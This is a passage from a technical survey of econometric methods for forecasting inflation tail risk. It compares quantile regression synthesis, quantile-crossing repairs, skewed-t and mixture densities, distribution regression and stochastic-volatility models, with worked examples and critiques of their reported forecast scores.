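*Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, a March 2026 paper by Genya Kobayashi and three colleagues, combines the models with a regression instead of an average. For each percentile, the forecasts of that percentile from four models become the predictors:

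πₜ = w₀,ₜ + w₁,ₜf₁,ₜ + w₂,ₜf₂,ₜ + w₃,ₜf₃,ₜ + w₄,ₜf₄,ₜ + εₜ

Here fⱼ,ₜ is model j's forecast, the weights w follow random walks, and εₜ has an asymmetric Laplace distribution with a scale that changes over time. The weights start at one quarter each, but they don't have to be positive or add up to 1. The intercept w₀,ₜ can correct an error that all four models share. If the models forecast the 95th percentile at 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2, any weighted average of them lies between 3.6 and 4.2. With equal weights and an intercept of 0.5, the synthesis forecasts 4.4.

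The method also allows for each model's uncertainty about its own forecast. It treats fⱼ,ₜ as an unknown quantity, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance that model j reports for its percentile. To forecast the next quarter, the computer repeats these steps for every draw the sampler has kept:

1. Take the latest weights and add one random-walk step to each.
2. Draw a percentile forecast from each of the four models' distributions.
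3. Add the intercept to the weighted sum of the four draws.

The forecast is the average of the results. Their spread measures uncertainty about the percentile, and in the US application it is much wider than any single model's spread.

Kobayashi and colleagues criticise the averaging method of Bernardi and colleagues for lacking a single probability model for combining quantiles and for being awkward to run and tune. Kobayashi's method is simpler to compute, but it estimates the weights from little data. The discount factor for the weights is set at 0.9 so that they can change quickly, which gives past data a total weight of only about ten quarters. At the 95th percentile, a sample of that size has on average half an observation above the line, while the regression has five unknowns, so the starting values and chance must strongly affect the tail weights.

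The four component models are dynamic quantile models of the kind Gonçalves and colleagues developed, with a discount factor of 0.95. The simplest has a constant and last quarter's inflation. Another adds long-run expected inflation, a third adds the unemployment gap and import prices, and the largest adds second lags of inflation and expected inflation. Kobayashi and colleagues fitted these models to US consumer prices from 1983 and produced forecasts from 1998 onwards. They trained the synthesis on those forecasts and scored it from the second quarter of 2014 to the end of 2019.

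For quarterly inflation, the synthesis had the lowest cumulative CRPS for most of that period, both unweighted and with extra weight on the right tail. With extra weight on the left tail, the largest component model had the lowest score at first, but by the end the synthesis and the three larger models had about the same score. For inflation over four quarters, the synthesis had the lowest score on all three measures in the second half of the period.

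This is weak evidence about how well the models forecast the tails. The scored period has only 23 quarters, so about one outcome should exceed a correct 95th percentile, and there is a 31% chance that none would. Inflation was also low and steady throughout. Kobayashi and colleagues measured all the scores relative to the simplest of the four models and did not include UC-SV or an equal-weighted average of the four. Including that average would have shown whether estimating the weights improved the forecasts.

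In the test on four-quarter inflation, the models predict the average rate over the four quarters ending in quarter t from data up to quarter t − 1. Three of those quarters are already known, so the forecast horizon is one quarter, not one year. The largest component model had the dominant weight in the synthesis, and the two produced similar forecasts, which suggests that most of the gain came from using more predictors.

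Kobayashi and colleagues also forecast GDP growth in 18 countries up to 2023. They combined three dynamic quantile models with a machine-learning quantile model based on regression trees. The table shows total CRPS relative to the tree-based model.

| Relative CRPS for GDP growth, 2010–2023 | Quarterly growth | Growth over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, each country separately | 1.030 | 0.897 |
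| Synthesis, sharing information across countries | 0.925 | 0.757 |
| Dynamic quantile model 1 | 1.034 | 0.796 |
| Dynamic quantile model 2 | 1.077 | 0.870 |
| Dynamic quantile model 3 | 1.034 | 0.798 |

The separate synthesis, the version used for US inflation, forecast better than most of its components before 2020, but its relative accuracy fell sharply in the pandemic. By 2023 it was barely better than the best of its quantile components for quarterly GDP growth and clearly worse than all three for annual growth. The version that shares information across countries was much less affected. GDP fell and rebounded in 2020 far more abruptly than inflation usually moves, so the result may not apply to inflation, but it shows that flexible weights can make a combination less reliable than the models it combines.

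## Turning separate quantile forecasts into one distribution

Researchers who estimate each percentile of inflation separately must then combine the 19 or so estimates into one forecast distribution. The estimates may be in the wrong order, and even when the order is right, they don't determine how probability is spread between neighbouring percentiles or beyond the outermost ones.

Suppose the fitted equations for next quarter's inflation, given last quarter's inflation x, are

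90th percentile = 1.0 + 0.9x

95th percentile = 1.6 + 0.8x

When x is 2%, the forecasts are 2.8% for the 90th percentile and 3.2% for the 95th. The lines meet when x is 6%, and when x is 8%, the 90th percentile is 8.2% and the 95th is 8.0%. That would mean a 10% chance of inflation above 8.2% but only a 5% chance above 8.0%, which is impossible.

Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, but this is a problem in practice only if they cross at values the predictors actually take. Crossing is more common when researchers estimate many percentiles, because neighbouring lines are then closer together. In this example, the lines cross only when inflation is above 6%, which is when a central bank most needs an accurate forecast of the upper tail.

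### Sorting and smoothing

In 2010 Victor Chernozhukov, Iván Fernández-Val and Alfred Galichon proposed sorting the quantile forecasts into increasing order. When x is 8%, the 90th percentile becomes 8.0% and the 95th becomes 8.2%.

Sorting crossed quantile forecasts always lowers their total quantile score. If the forecasts for two levels p₁ < p₂ are out of order by d points, swapping them lowers the sum of their scores by exactly (p₂ − p₁) × d, whatever inflation turns out to be. Here the reduction is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If inflation is 9%, for example, the sum falls from 1.67 to 1.66. Repairing crossed forecasts therefore improves CRPS only slightly.

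The shape of the distribution is a bigger problem. When x is 6.2%, the two forecasts are 6.58% and 6.56%. Sorting them leaves 5% of the probability in an interval only 0.02 percentage points wide. The density there is 2.5, more than six times the peak of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

In 2017, Thais Rodrigues and Yanan Fan proposed a smoother correction, which Pfarrhofer adapted to inflation percentiles that drift over time. The asymmetric Laplace distribution fitted for one percentile also implies a value for every other percentile, and the correction uses these implied values.

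1. For each fitted level p, with forecast qₚ and scale σ, compute the implied forecast at every other level r. It is qₚ + σ/(1 − p) × log(r/p) if r is below p, and qₚ − σ/p × log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if r is above p. With 19 levels, each percentile then has one direct estimate and 18 implied ones.
2. Combine the 19 estimates of each percentile with a Gaussian process regression, a method of fitting smooth curves. The result is a weighted average in which estimates from nearby levels count more. A bandwidth sets how fast the weights fall with distance.
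3. Choose the smallest bandwidth that puts all the percentiles in order.

A large enough bandwidth always puts the percentiles in the right order, because it weights the 19 fits almost equally. Each fitted asymmetric Laplace distribution has its own percentiles in order, so their equal average does too. In the example with x at 8%, suppose σ is 0.18 for the 90th percentile and 0.10 for the 95th, which is about right for inflation with a standard deviation of 1 point. The fit for the 90th percentile then implies a 95th percentile of 8.34%, and the fit for the 95th implies a 90th percentile of 7.89%. Averaging the two fits equally gives 8.05% for the 90th percentile and 8.17% for the 95th.

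The implied values can be poor, though, because the asymmetric Laplace distribution describes inflation badly far from the fitted percentile. If inflation is normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, the fit for the 5th percentile puts the 95th percentile 6.1 points higher, but the true distance is 3.3. A wide bandwidth gives such values more weight. The smallest bandwidth that puts the percentiles in the right order avoids most of this distortion, but the two that crossed may still be almost equal.

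Pfarrhofer tried both a separate bandwidth for each quarter and a single bandwidth for the whole sample. The single bandwidth has to be the largest that any quarter needs. It gives percentiles that move more smoothly over time, but one quarter that needs a large bandwidth changes the forecasts for all the others.

### Filling in the density

Even percentiles in the right order don't determine a density. The most common way to get one comes from Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone, who studied the risk of low US GDP growth in 2019. They fitted a skewed-t distribution, whose density is

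f(y) = (2/s) × t(z; ν) × T(αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1),  z = (y − μ)/s

Here t and T are the density and cumulative distribution functions of Student's t distribution. The parameter μ sets the location, s the spread, α the skewness and ν the thickness of the tails. If α is zero and ν is infinite, the distribution is normal. The four fitted parameters are those that bring the distribution's 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles closest to their forecasts. López-Salido and Loria used the same family of distributions for inflation.

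Four percentiles are only just enough to fit four parameters, so small errors in them can change the tails considerably. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point has quartiles 0.67 points from its centre and 5th and 95th percentiles 1.64 points from it. If the estimates of those two outer percentiles were each 0.23 points too far out, the fitted distribution would have ν equal to 5, and its log density 4 points above the centre would be −5.5 instead of the normal distribution's −8.9. With 120 independent quarters of data, the standard error of a 95th percentile estimate is about 0.19 points, so errors of this size are common.

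Kernel smoothing does not impose a family of distributions. In his 2017 paper on averaging quantile regressions, Korobilis pooled all the simulated draws for the 19 percentiles and fitted a smooth curve to their histogram. Each percentile supplies 1/19, or 5.3%, of the draws. Only about half of the draws for the 95th percentile lie above its central estimate, so the pooled distribution gives values above that estimate a probability of roughly 2.6% instead of 5%. Pooling 19 exact percentiles of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gives a standard deviation of only 0.86 before smoothing. How far the tails extend depends on the width of the kernel and the spread of the draws, and with an asymmetric Laplace likelihood that spread measures the real uncertainty poorly.

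Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2023), in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions*, proposed a less restrictive method. They sort the forecast percentiles, spread the probability evenly between each neighbouring pair, and attach normal tails at the ends. With percentiles in steps of five, the density between two neighbours is 0.05 divided by the distance between them. For the upper tail, they take the normal distribution whose 90th and 95th percentiles equal the forecasts and use the part above the 95th.

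| Method | Between percentiles | Beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed-t | One smooth peak, possibly skewed | A t-shaped tail, with its thickness set by the four matched percentiles |
| Kernel smoothing | Smoothed draws | Whatever the kernel and the spread of the draws provide |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Even spread between neighbours | A normal tail, with its width set by the two outermost percentiles |

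For US GDP growth, Mitchell and colleagues matched or slightly improved on the accuracy of the skewed-t densities. They also found that the same quantile regressions imply densities with several peaks in recessions, which a skewed-t cannot represent because it has only one peak. Some of those peaks may be estimation error. If an error halves the distance between two neighbouring percentiles, the density between them doubles. Mitchell and colleagues note that estimating too many percentiles can add noise, and found that intermediate numbers such as 19 tended to work best.

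The choice of tail can dominate the log score. Suppose the sorted forecasts of the 90th and 95th percentiles are 8.0% and 8.2%, and inflation turns out to be 10%. The normal tail through these two points has a standard deviation of 0.55, and the log score is −12.4. If the 95th percentile had been 8.4%, the standard deviation would be 1.10 and the log score −5.8. Over 80 quarters, that difference on a single outcome changes the average log score by 0.08, which is close to the 0.11 by which Chan's drifting-feedback model beat UC-SV for consumer prices a year ahead. When two percentiles cross and end up almost equal after sorting, the tail is so thin that a single surprise could decide the ranking.

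Mitchell and colleagues report that Student-t and extreme-value tails gave much the same results as normal ones for GDP growth. For inflation, reporting log scores under more than one tail assumption is safer.

### Estimating the percentiles together

Repairs after estimation do not use what one percentile's regression could contribute to its neighbours'. Kohns and Szendrei (2025), in *Joint Quantile Shrinkage*, estimate all the percentiles at once, with a prior that links them. If q numbers the percentiles from lowest to highest, the quantile is α_q + xₜ′β_q, and the slopes follow

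β_q = β_q₋₁ + η_q

The coefficients follow the same kind of random walk as in the drifting-coefficient models, but they change from one percentile to the next instead of over time. The walk starts from a vector β₀ that all percentiles share, and its steps η_q have a horseshoe prior. The sampler can use standard state-space methods.

Shrinking the steps makes the lines more nearly parallel, which moves the crossing point farther away. The prior therefore makes crossing less likely but does not rule it out. Two lines cross where the predictor equals the difference between their intercepts divided by the difference between their slopes. In the opening example that is 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the prior halves the difference in slopes and leaves the intercepts alone, the lines cross at 12, which is higher than almost any rate of inflation in the post-war United States.

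Kohns and Szendrei measured crossing by the share of fitted percentiles that sorting would move. In simulations with 300 observations, sorting would move 67% to 75% of the percentiles from separate Bayesian regressions with flat priors, 34% to 61% from separate regressions with horseshoe priors, and at most 1.2% from the basic version of the joint prior. Separate regressions sometimes recovered the coefficients more accurately in a design where some predictors mattered only in the tails.

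They also forecast euro-area industrial production and an index of financial stress, using monthly data from 1999 to 2018. Their model was a quantile vector autoregression, which forecasts each percentile of several variables from their past values. The joint prior cut the share of percentiles that were out of order from 36.7% to 0.09%. The table shows average CRPS for the two variables, relative to separate regressions with flat priors. The 2010 method by Howard Bondell, Brian Reich and Huixia Wang constrains the percentiles so that they cannot cross.

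| Relative CRPS | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions, horseshoe prior | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.908 |
| Joint estimation, crossing forbidden (2010) | 0.872 | 0.866 | 0.859 |
| Joint estimation, new prior | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.857 |

Ordinary shrinkage accounts for about two-thirds of the 14% gain, and joint estimation for most of the rest. The new prior is at most one percentage point better than the 2010 constraint. The model's coefficients differ across percentiles but stay fixed over time, so the study does not show how well such a prior would work with coefficients that also change over time. It also reports no results for inflation.

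*Quantile Vector Autoregression without Crossing* (Ando, Hoshino and Tsay, 2026) rules out crossing by rewriting the predictors. If lagged inflation x always lies between 0 and 10, every x is a weighted average of those two end points, with weight x/10 on 10. The forecast for each percentile is the same weighted average of its values at 0 and 10, so if the percentiles are in order at both ends, they are in order everywhere between them. In the opening example, the 90th and 95th percentiles are in order at 0 (1.0 and 1.6) but not at 10 (10.0 and 9.6), so the estimator would have to change the lines until the 95th percentile was above the 90th at 10 as well.

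With several predictors, the end points become the corners of a simplex, which generalises the triangle to more dimensions and has one more corner than there are predictors. The simplex must enclose all the data, so some corners lie far outside the data. For example, a quantile vector autoregression with four variables and two lags has eight predictors. If lagged inflation has ranged from −2% to 10%, one corner has lagged inflation at 94% in the coordinates that Ando and colleagues describe as convenient. The percentiles must be in order even at that corner. If the 90th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 points apart when every predictor is at its minimum, the slope on that lag can be at most 0.008 lower for the 95th percentile than for the 90th. The distribution can therefore widen as inflation rises but can hardly narrow.

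Ando and colleagues acknowledge that a few extreme observations can make the restriction too strong. They suggest building the simplex around the central 90% of the data, but the guarantee then doesn't hold outside that region. A record low in a predictor would also break the guarantee. They applied the method to daily returns on US exchange-traded funds, which provide far more observations than any quarterly inflation series.

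### A mixture of normal distributions

A model that estimates the whole distribution at once has no percentiles to cross and no gaps to fill. Schröder (2024), in *Mixing it up*, uses a mixture density regression, in which the forecast density for US consumer price inflation is

f(πₜ₊ₕ) = Σ w_c(xₜ) × N(xₜ′β_c, s_c²)

The model has up to five components. Each component c is an ordinary regression with normal errors and has a weight w_c. The first component gets a share of the total weight, the second gets a share of what is left, and so on. Each share comes from a logistic regression on the predictors, with a horseshoe prior on its coefficients. The parameters are constant over time, but the weights change every quarter with the predictors, so the shape of the distribution changes too.

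Suppose the forecast is a mixture of two normal components, a calm one with mean 2% and standard deviation 1, and a surge one with mean 7% and standard deviation 2. If the log-odds of the surge component are −3 + 0.1 × energy price inflation, its weight is 4.7% when energy prices are flat and 26.9% when they are rising at 20% a year. The chance of inflation above 5% rises from 4% to 23%, while the chance of deflation falls only from 2.2% to 1.7%. A regression for the mean with normal errors of constant variance could not produce such a large change in the upper tail with so little change in the lower one.

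Schröder forecast one to twelve quarters ahead, starting from data for 1974 to 1996 and ending with a forecast for the third quarter of 2023. The predictors were four lags of inflation, domestic and global activity, energy, food and metal prices, a credit spread and the policy rate. The rival models all used the same predictors and included a plain autoregression, versions with drifting coefficients, changing volatility or both, and a fixed-coefficient quantile regression.

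The table shows p-values from the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether the PITs are uniform and gives more weight to the tails than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does. A value below 0.05 is evidence of poor calibration.

| Anderson–Darling p-value | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density regression | 0.703 | 0.407 | 0.058 | 0.408 |
| Autoregression | 0.375 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
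| Drifting coefficients | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Changing volatility | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Drifting coefficients and changing volatility | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Quantile regression | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Only the mixture passes at all four horizons. It fails a test for independence at twelve quarters, but overlapping forecasts would fail that test even if they were correct. The overlap also makes the other long-horizon p-values approximate.

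The mixture's point forecasts had root mean squared errors 8 to 17% below the autoregression's at the horizons Schröder highlights. The autoregression with changing volatility did even better at four, eight and twelve quarters. The comparison with drifting coefficients is less informative, because the model with both drifting coefficients and changing volatility made errors 1.5 to 2.6 times as large as the autoregression's. Its dozen drifting coefficients appear to have been poorly estimated. The study did not include UC-SV.

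Schröder writes that the mixture also beats most of its rivals on CRPS, especially at longer horizons, but the table in the supplement shows the plain autoregression ahead at nine of the twelve horizons. That table is doubtful, though. It lists a CRPS of 7.59 for the mixture one quarter ahead, although the mixture's root mean squared error is only 2.04. Even a normal forecast centred exactly on the outcome would need a standard deviation of about 32 points to score that badly. The values may come from a few quarters rather than the whole test period. The calibration results are therefore the better evidence for the mixture, but they do not settle whether it is more accurate than a simple model.

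### A probability for every threshold

Quantile regression fixes a probability and estimates a level of inflation. Distribution regression does the reverse, fixing a level y and estimating the probability that inflation will be at or below it. Wang, Oka and Zhu (2024), in *Inflation Target at Risk*, let the coefficients drift:

P(πₜ₊ₕ ≤ y) = Φ(xₜ′β_y,ₜ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and β_y,ₜ follows a random walk. They estimate one such equation for every 0.1 points across the range of observed inflation. This form suits central banks, whose targets and limits are levels of inflation.

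Separate equations can still contradict each other, for example by giving inflation below 3% a higher probability than inflation below 4%. Wang and colleagues prevent this inside the sampler. For each threshold in turn, the sampler draws the slopes freely, then draws each quarter's intercept from a normal distribution cut off so that the probability stays between those at the neighbouring thresholds. This works because the intercepts change over time, so the sampler can adjust a separate one in each quarter. Wang and colleagues say the same method could keep the percentiles in order in a quantile regression, but they did not test this.

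The tails remain a weak point. There is almost no information for estimating the equation at a threshold that inflation has passed only two or three times, and the grid stops at the most extreme observed value. Wang and colleagues report no log scores, which would depend on how the distribution continues beyond that value.

The January 2026 version of the paper forecasts US consumer prices one to four quarters ahead, from 2000 to 2024. Every model except UC-SV uses eight predictors, including past and expected inflation, unemployment and energy prices. The table gives average CRPS separately for crisis quarters (2008–10 and 2020–22) and for all other quarters.

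| CRPS | Distribution regression, drifting | Quantile regression, drifting | UC-SV | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline, calm, 1 quarter | 0.883 | 0.926 | 0.910 | 0.905 |
| Headline, calm, 4 quarters | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.902 |
| Headline, crisis, 1 quarter | 1.910 | 2.195 | 1.917 | 1.975 |
| Headline, crisis, 4 quarters | 2.135 | 2.181 | 1.938 | 2.569 |
| Core, calm, 1 quarter | 0.334 | 0.331 | 0.302 | 0.346 |
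| Core, calm, 4 quarters | 0.340 | 0.366 | 0.300 | 0.369 |
| Core, crisis, 1 quarter | 0.792 | 1.058 | 0.977 | 0.952 |
| Core, crisis, 4 quarters | 1.226 | 1.122 | 0.971 | 1.149 |

Across all four horizons, distribution regression has a lower CRPS than drifting quantile regression in 12 of 16 comparisons, but beats UC-SV in only 7. UC-SV, which uses no predictors, wins every comparison for core inflation in calm quarters. Distribution regression does best for core inflation in crises, up to three quarters ahead, but that result rests on 24 quarters from two episodes. Wang and colleagues do not test whether the differences are significant, and their conclusion that the model forecasts distributions more accurately than its rivals is too strong. Distribution regression is well calibrated, passing all five of their tests for headline inflation at both one and four quarters ahead, but UC-SV passes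 them too.

The model is more useful for studying what drives each tail. Wang and colleagues changed energy price inflation by 10 percentage points in each quarter from 2015 to 2024 and recomputed the one-quarter-ahead forecasts. The chance of headline inflation above 4% rose when energy inflation was higher and fell when it was lower, but the chance of deflation hardly moved. A one-percentage-point change in unemployment had almost no effect on the chance of high inflation and a small effect on the chance of deflation, mainly before 2021.

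They also found that a rise in energy inflation usually added more to the risk of high inflation than an equal fall removed, except in 2021–22, when the fall had the larger effect. The shape of Φ alone would produce this pattern. For example, if a change in energy prices moves xₜ′β up or down by 0.5, a 10% chance of high inflation rises to 22% or falls to 4%. A 90% chance, which is close to the level in 2022, rises to 96% or falls to 78%. So the asymmetry does not show that the underlying effect of energy prices changed.

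The finding on deflation may also apply only to the recent period. Wang and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a forecast among its predictors, to explain the rise in deflation risk in 2008. Falling energy and food prices were among the main causes, along with falling GDP. Their data appendix lists the series code for food prices under both food and energy. This is probably a misprint, but the results on energy hold only if it is.

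## Quantile models and their rivals through the inflation surge

The case for modelling each percentile of inflation separately rests largely on the fact that, in US forecasts since the 1970s, the upper percentiles have moved much more than the lower ones. Skewed distributions could explain this pattern, but so could symmetric ones whose mean and spread rise together.

### Symmetric forecasts with uneven tails

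Suppose this year's forecast is normal with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and next year's is normal with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The 95th percentile rises by about 3.6 points, from 3.32% to 6.96%. Although both forecasts are symmetric, the 5th percentile rises by only about 0.4 points, from 0.68% to 1.04%.

When the mean of a normal distribution rises by 2 points and its standard deviation by 1, the 95th percentile rises by 2 + 1.645 = 3.645 points and the 5th percentile by 2 − 1.645 = 0.355 points. The two percentiles move by different distances only when both the mean and the standard deviation change. If only the mean had risen, both percentiles would have risen by 2 points, and if only the standard deviation had risen, they would have moved 1.645 points in opposite directions.

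Skewness in past inflation also does not prove that any single year's distribution was skewed. If inflation followed the first forecast in half of all years and the second in the other half, the pooled outcomes would have a skewness of about 0.8, compared with 0 for a normal distribution, even though neither forecast is skewed.

In *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020) made this argument about GDP growth, whose lower percentiles move most, and thought they were the first to do so. Their 2022 revision added inflation forecasts and became the journal article *Capturing Macro‐Economic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (2024).

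Their main model is a vector autoregression in GDP growth, unemployment, inflation in the GDP price index, the Federal Reserve's policy rate and an index of financial conditions. Its coefficients are constant, but the size of its shocks changes over time. In the model, shocks to the variables and shocks to volatility are independent, yet the estimated mean and volatility of inflation tend to rise together because a run of large upward surprises raises both the forecast mean, through the lags, and the estimated volatility. In full-sample estimates, the average of the top 5% of the inflation distribution varied about twice as much as the average of the bottom 5%.

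A second model, which can produce skewed forecasts, has a common volatility factor that also enters the equations for the variables themselves, much as volatility does in Chan's model. Carriero and colleagues compared both models with quantile regression, using the data available at each forecast date from 1985 onwards. The table shows the two models' scores for average inflation over the next four quarters, divided by those of quantile regression, so values below 1 mean the vector autoregressions did better.

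| Score relative to quantile regression | Symmetric model, 1985–2019 | Symmetric model, 1985–2021 | Skewed model, 1985–2019 | Skewed model, 1985–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile score, 5th percentile | 0.518 | 0.545 | 0.747 | 0.757 |
| Quantile score, 95th percentile | 0.697 | 0.647 | 0.707 | 0.684 |
| CRPS weighted to the left tail | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.963 | 0.972 |
| CRPS weighted to the right tail | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.879 | 0.878 |

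The symmetric model scores better than quantile regression in every comparison, though only its gain at the 5th percentile is significant at the 5% level. Carriero and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the two approaches perform comparably across GDP growth, unemployment and inflation. For unemployment, quantile regression scored better at the 95th percentile.

The two columns for each model also allow a rough calculation for 2020 and 2021. Adding those years raises quantile regression's average score at the 95th percentile from 0.165 to 0.211, so the scores for the eight or so extra forecasts must have averaged about 1.0, six times the earlier level. The symmetric model's scores for those forecasts averaged about 0.5. Both models missed badly at the start of the surge, quantile regression by about twice as much.

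The quantile regression is a weak benchmark, however, because it has fixed coefficients, four predictors and no shrinkage. In the separate study of shrinkage by the same three economists, a Minnesota prior alone improved quantile regression's score for core inflation at the 95th percentile by 17% at this horizon. Core inflation is a different price index from the one tested here, but a gain of this size would remove roughly half of the symmetric model's advantage. The test also goes no further than four quarters ahead and includes no quantile model with drifting coefficients.

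### Skew within a single forecast

Defenders of quantile models can reply that a symmetric model can get the history of the tails right but still misstate the risks on a particular date. Take the forecast with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 1.8. Suppose the true distribution has the same mean and standard deviation but is a two-piece normal, the form the Bank of England used for its fan charts. This distribution's most likely value is 2.83%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 below that value and 2.46 above it.

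The symmetric forecast gives a 4.8% chance each to inflation below 1% and inflation above 7%, but the true chances are 1.9% and 6.4%. A central bank relying on this forecast would wrongly conclude that the risks are balanced, even though the forecast has exactly the right mean and variance.

The mistake would be hard to detect from forecast scores because the two 95th percentiles, 6.96% and 7.29%, differ by 0.33 points. With a distribution this wide, the standard error of a 95th percentile estimated from 120 independent quarters is about the same size. A quantile regression could therefore have the right form and still forecast worse than the symmetric model, because its estimation error is as large as the skew it is meant to capture.

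Carriero and colleagues also tested whether the second model's simulated outcomes were symmetric at each forecast date. For inflation, the test rejected symmetry at 37% of dates one quarter ahead and 53% of dates four quarters ahead, when a symmetric distribution should give about 5%. For GDP growth, the rates were 7% and 19%. Inflation is therefore a more promising case for skewed forecasts than GDP growth, where most of the research on tail risk began. But the skewed model did no better than the symmetric one in the table, and it did clearly worse at the 5th percentile.

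Simulations support the same conclusion. When Carriero and colleagues generated data with strong skew, the model that allows skew forecast better than both the symmetric model and quantile regression, and the symmetric model did at least as well as quantile regression. So forecasters have reason to model the skew in inflation if it is strong, but quantile regression may not be the best way to do so in short samples.

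### A test on 112 monthly series

A single inflation series cannot show whether quantile models work well in general. *Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting* (Surprenant, 2025), a Bank of Canada working paper, uses 112 monthly US series, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. The forecasts run from 1980 to June 2022, at horizons of one to twelve months.

The quantile vector autoregression has two equations, one for the target series and one for the same index of financial conditions. Each equation uses one lag and has its own coefficients at each of 100 quantile levels. To simulate a future path, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each equation. If it draws 0.93 for inflation, it computes next month's inflation with the coefficients for the nearest level, then uses the result as the starting point for the following month. Thousands of such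 paths give a distribution at every horizon. This avoids repeating a 95th percentile forecast twelve times, since each month of a path can come from a different part of the distribution.

The three rivals are ordinary vector autoregressions with the same two variables and one lag. One has normal shocks with constant variance. Another uses GARCH, a formula in which this month's variance depends on last month's variance and squared shock. The third has stochastic volatility that follows a random walk. Surprenant scored them all on CRPS with extra weight on both tails and counted a win or loss only when a Diebold–Mariano test was significant at the 5% level.

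The quantile model beat the constant-variance model in 25 to 50% of the series, depending on the horizon, and the GARCH model in about 25%. Its gains were concentrated in labour market, interest rate and exchange rate series, and many exceeded 10%. It beat the stochastic volatility model in only about 10% of series. It did worse than the GARCH and stochastic volatility models in about 18% of series one month ahead and in 5 to 10% at longer horizons. The paper's claim that the quantile model almost never does significantly worse is fair for the constant-variance benchmark, but the results against stochastic volatility were closer to even.

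The quantile model was weakest on prices. They made up most of the few cases where all three rivals beat it, and they account for most of its problems in the short sample from 2020 to mid-2022. (One sentence in the paper gives prices the interest-rate group's number, but the rest of the discussion makes clear that it means prices.) The cases where stochastic volatility won by large margins were also mostly prices. Adding a common factor extracted from all 112 series helped with prices in the 1990s and 2010s, though scores generally changed by less than 5%.

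The likely reason is that the two models widen their forecasts differently. In the quantile model, the width depends only on last month's inflation and financial conditions. With stochastic volatility, it depends on how large recent shocks have been, so forecasts stay wide through a turbulent decade even in a month when inflation is ordinary and credit is easy. The calibration tests fit this explanation. The quantile model's one-month 90% intervals contained about the right share of outcomes in almost half of the series, but in over 90% of series the share was wrong or the misses came in clusters. Misses would be expected to cluster if the model's intervals narrowed too quickly after large shocks.

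Stochastic volatility also had failures. Its random walk in volatility gave such poor forecasts of the oil price that Surprenant left that series out of the graph comparing the two models.

### What the pandemic did to drifting volatility

US GDP fell at an annual rate of about 31% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose at about 34% in the third. These swings affected the inflation forecasts of any model that included output. Once the lockdown quarter was in the data, the symmetric model of Carriero and colleagues lowered its 5th percentile for inflation over the next four quarters from 0.2% to −4.1%, and its 95th from 2.7% to 1.7%. The range between them more than doubled just before inflation began to surge.

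Quantile regressions for GDP growth fared worse. Their forecasts for the last quarter of 2020 had a 5th percentile of 13.5% and a 95th percentile of −2.1%, an extreme case of quantile crossing. The coefficient on lagged growth at the 95th percentile had gone from 0.45 to −0.44 within two quarters. Models that use only past inflation, such as UC-SV or Pfarrhofer's drifting levels, avoided this problem because inflation swung much less than GDP growth in 2020.

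An outlier in inflation itself would cause a different problem. With a random walk in log volatility, each change in the size of shocks is permanent on average, so one enormous shock raises the model's forecast of volatility for the next three years. In UC-SV with γ at 0.2, if a shock is ten times its usual size, the most probable standard deviation for that quarter is about four times the old one. At the speed worked out earlier for this model, the estimate would still be about twice the old value a year later, even if every later shock were ordinary.

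Outlier-robust models add a second, temporary source of large shocks. The shock in quarter t becomes

ηₜ = oₜ × σₜ × ζₜ

where σₜ is the drifting standard deviation, ζₜ is a standard normal draw and oₜ is an outlier factor. The factor equals 1 in most quarters, but with a small probability p it takes a value between, say, 2 and 10. It has no memory, so a large oₜ has no effect on the next quarter's forecast. Stock and Watson added a factor of this kind to UC-SV in 2016. Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Elmar Mertens later developed a version for vector autoregressions in response to the pandemic.

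The larger a shock is, the more likely the method is to treat it as an outlier rather than a rise in volatility. Suppose outliers occur once every four years on average, so p is 1/16. Under the UC-SV settings above, a shock ten times the usual size would have a probability above 90% of being an outlier, and the forecast of future volatility would barely change. A shock three times the usual size would have a probability below 20%, and the model would mostly attribute it to higher volatility.

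Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri proposed another solution in 2020. They let the size of all shocks jump by an estimated factor in the first months of the pandemic and then decay. They found that dropping the pandemic observations was acceptable for estimating the coefficients but produced forecasts that greatly understated uncertainty.

Such corrections may improve forecasts of tail risk only slightly. Carriero and colleagues report that adding an outlier treatment to their models left the results for 2020 and 2021 qualitatively similar, though they do not publish the figures.

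### Why the surge was a different problem

Inflation in 2021–23 brought a run of surprises in the same direction. An outlier factor doesn't help a model forecast such a run and may make its forecasts worse. If the model attributes the first few upward surprises to one-off noise, it doesn't raise its estimate of the trend and keeps forecasting a return to 2%. After decades of quiet inflation, the models already tended to treat surprises as noise. By 2004, UC-SV attributed only about 15% of a surprise to the trend.

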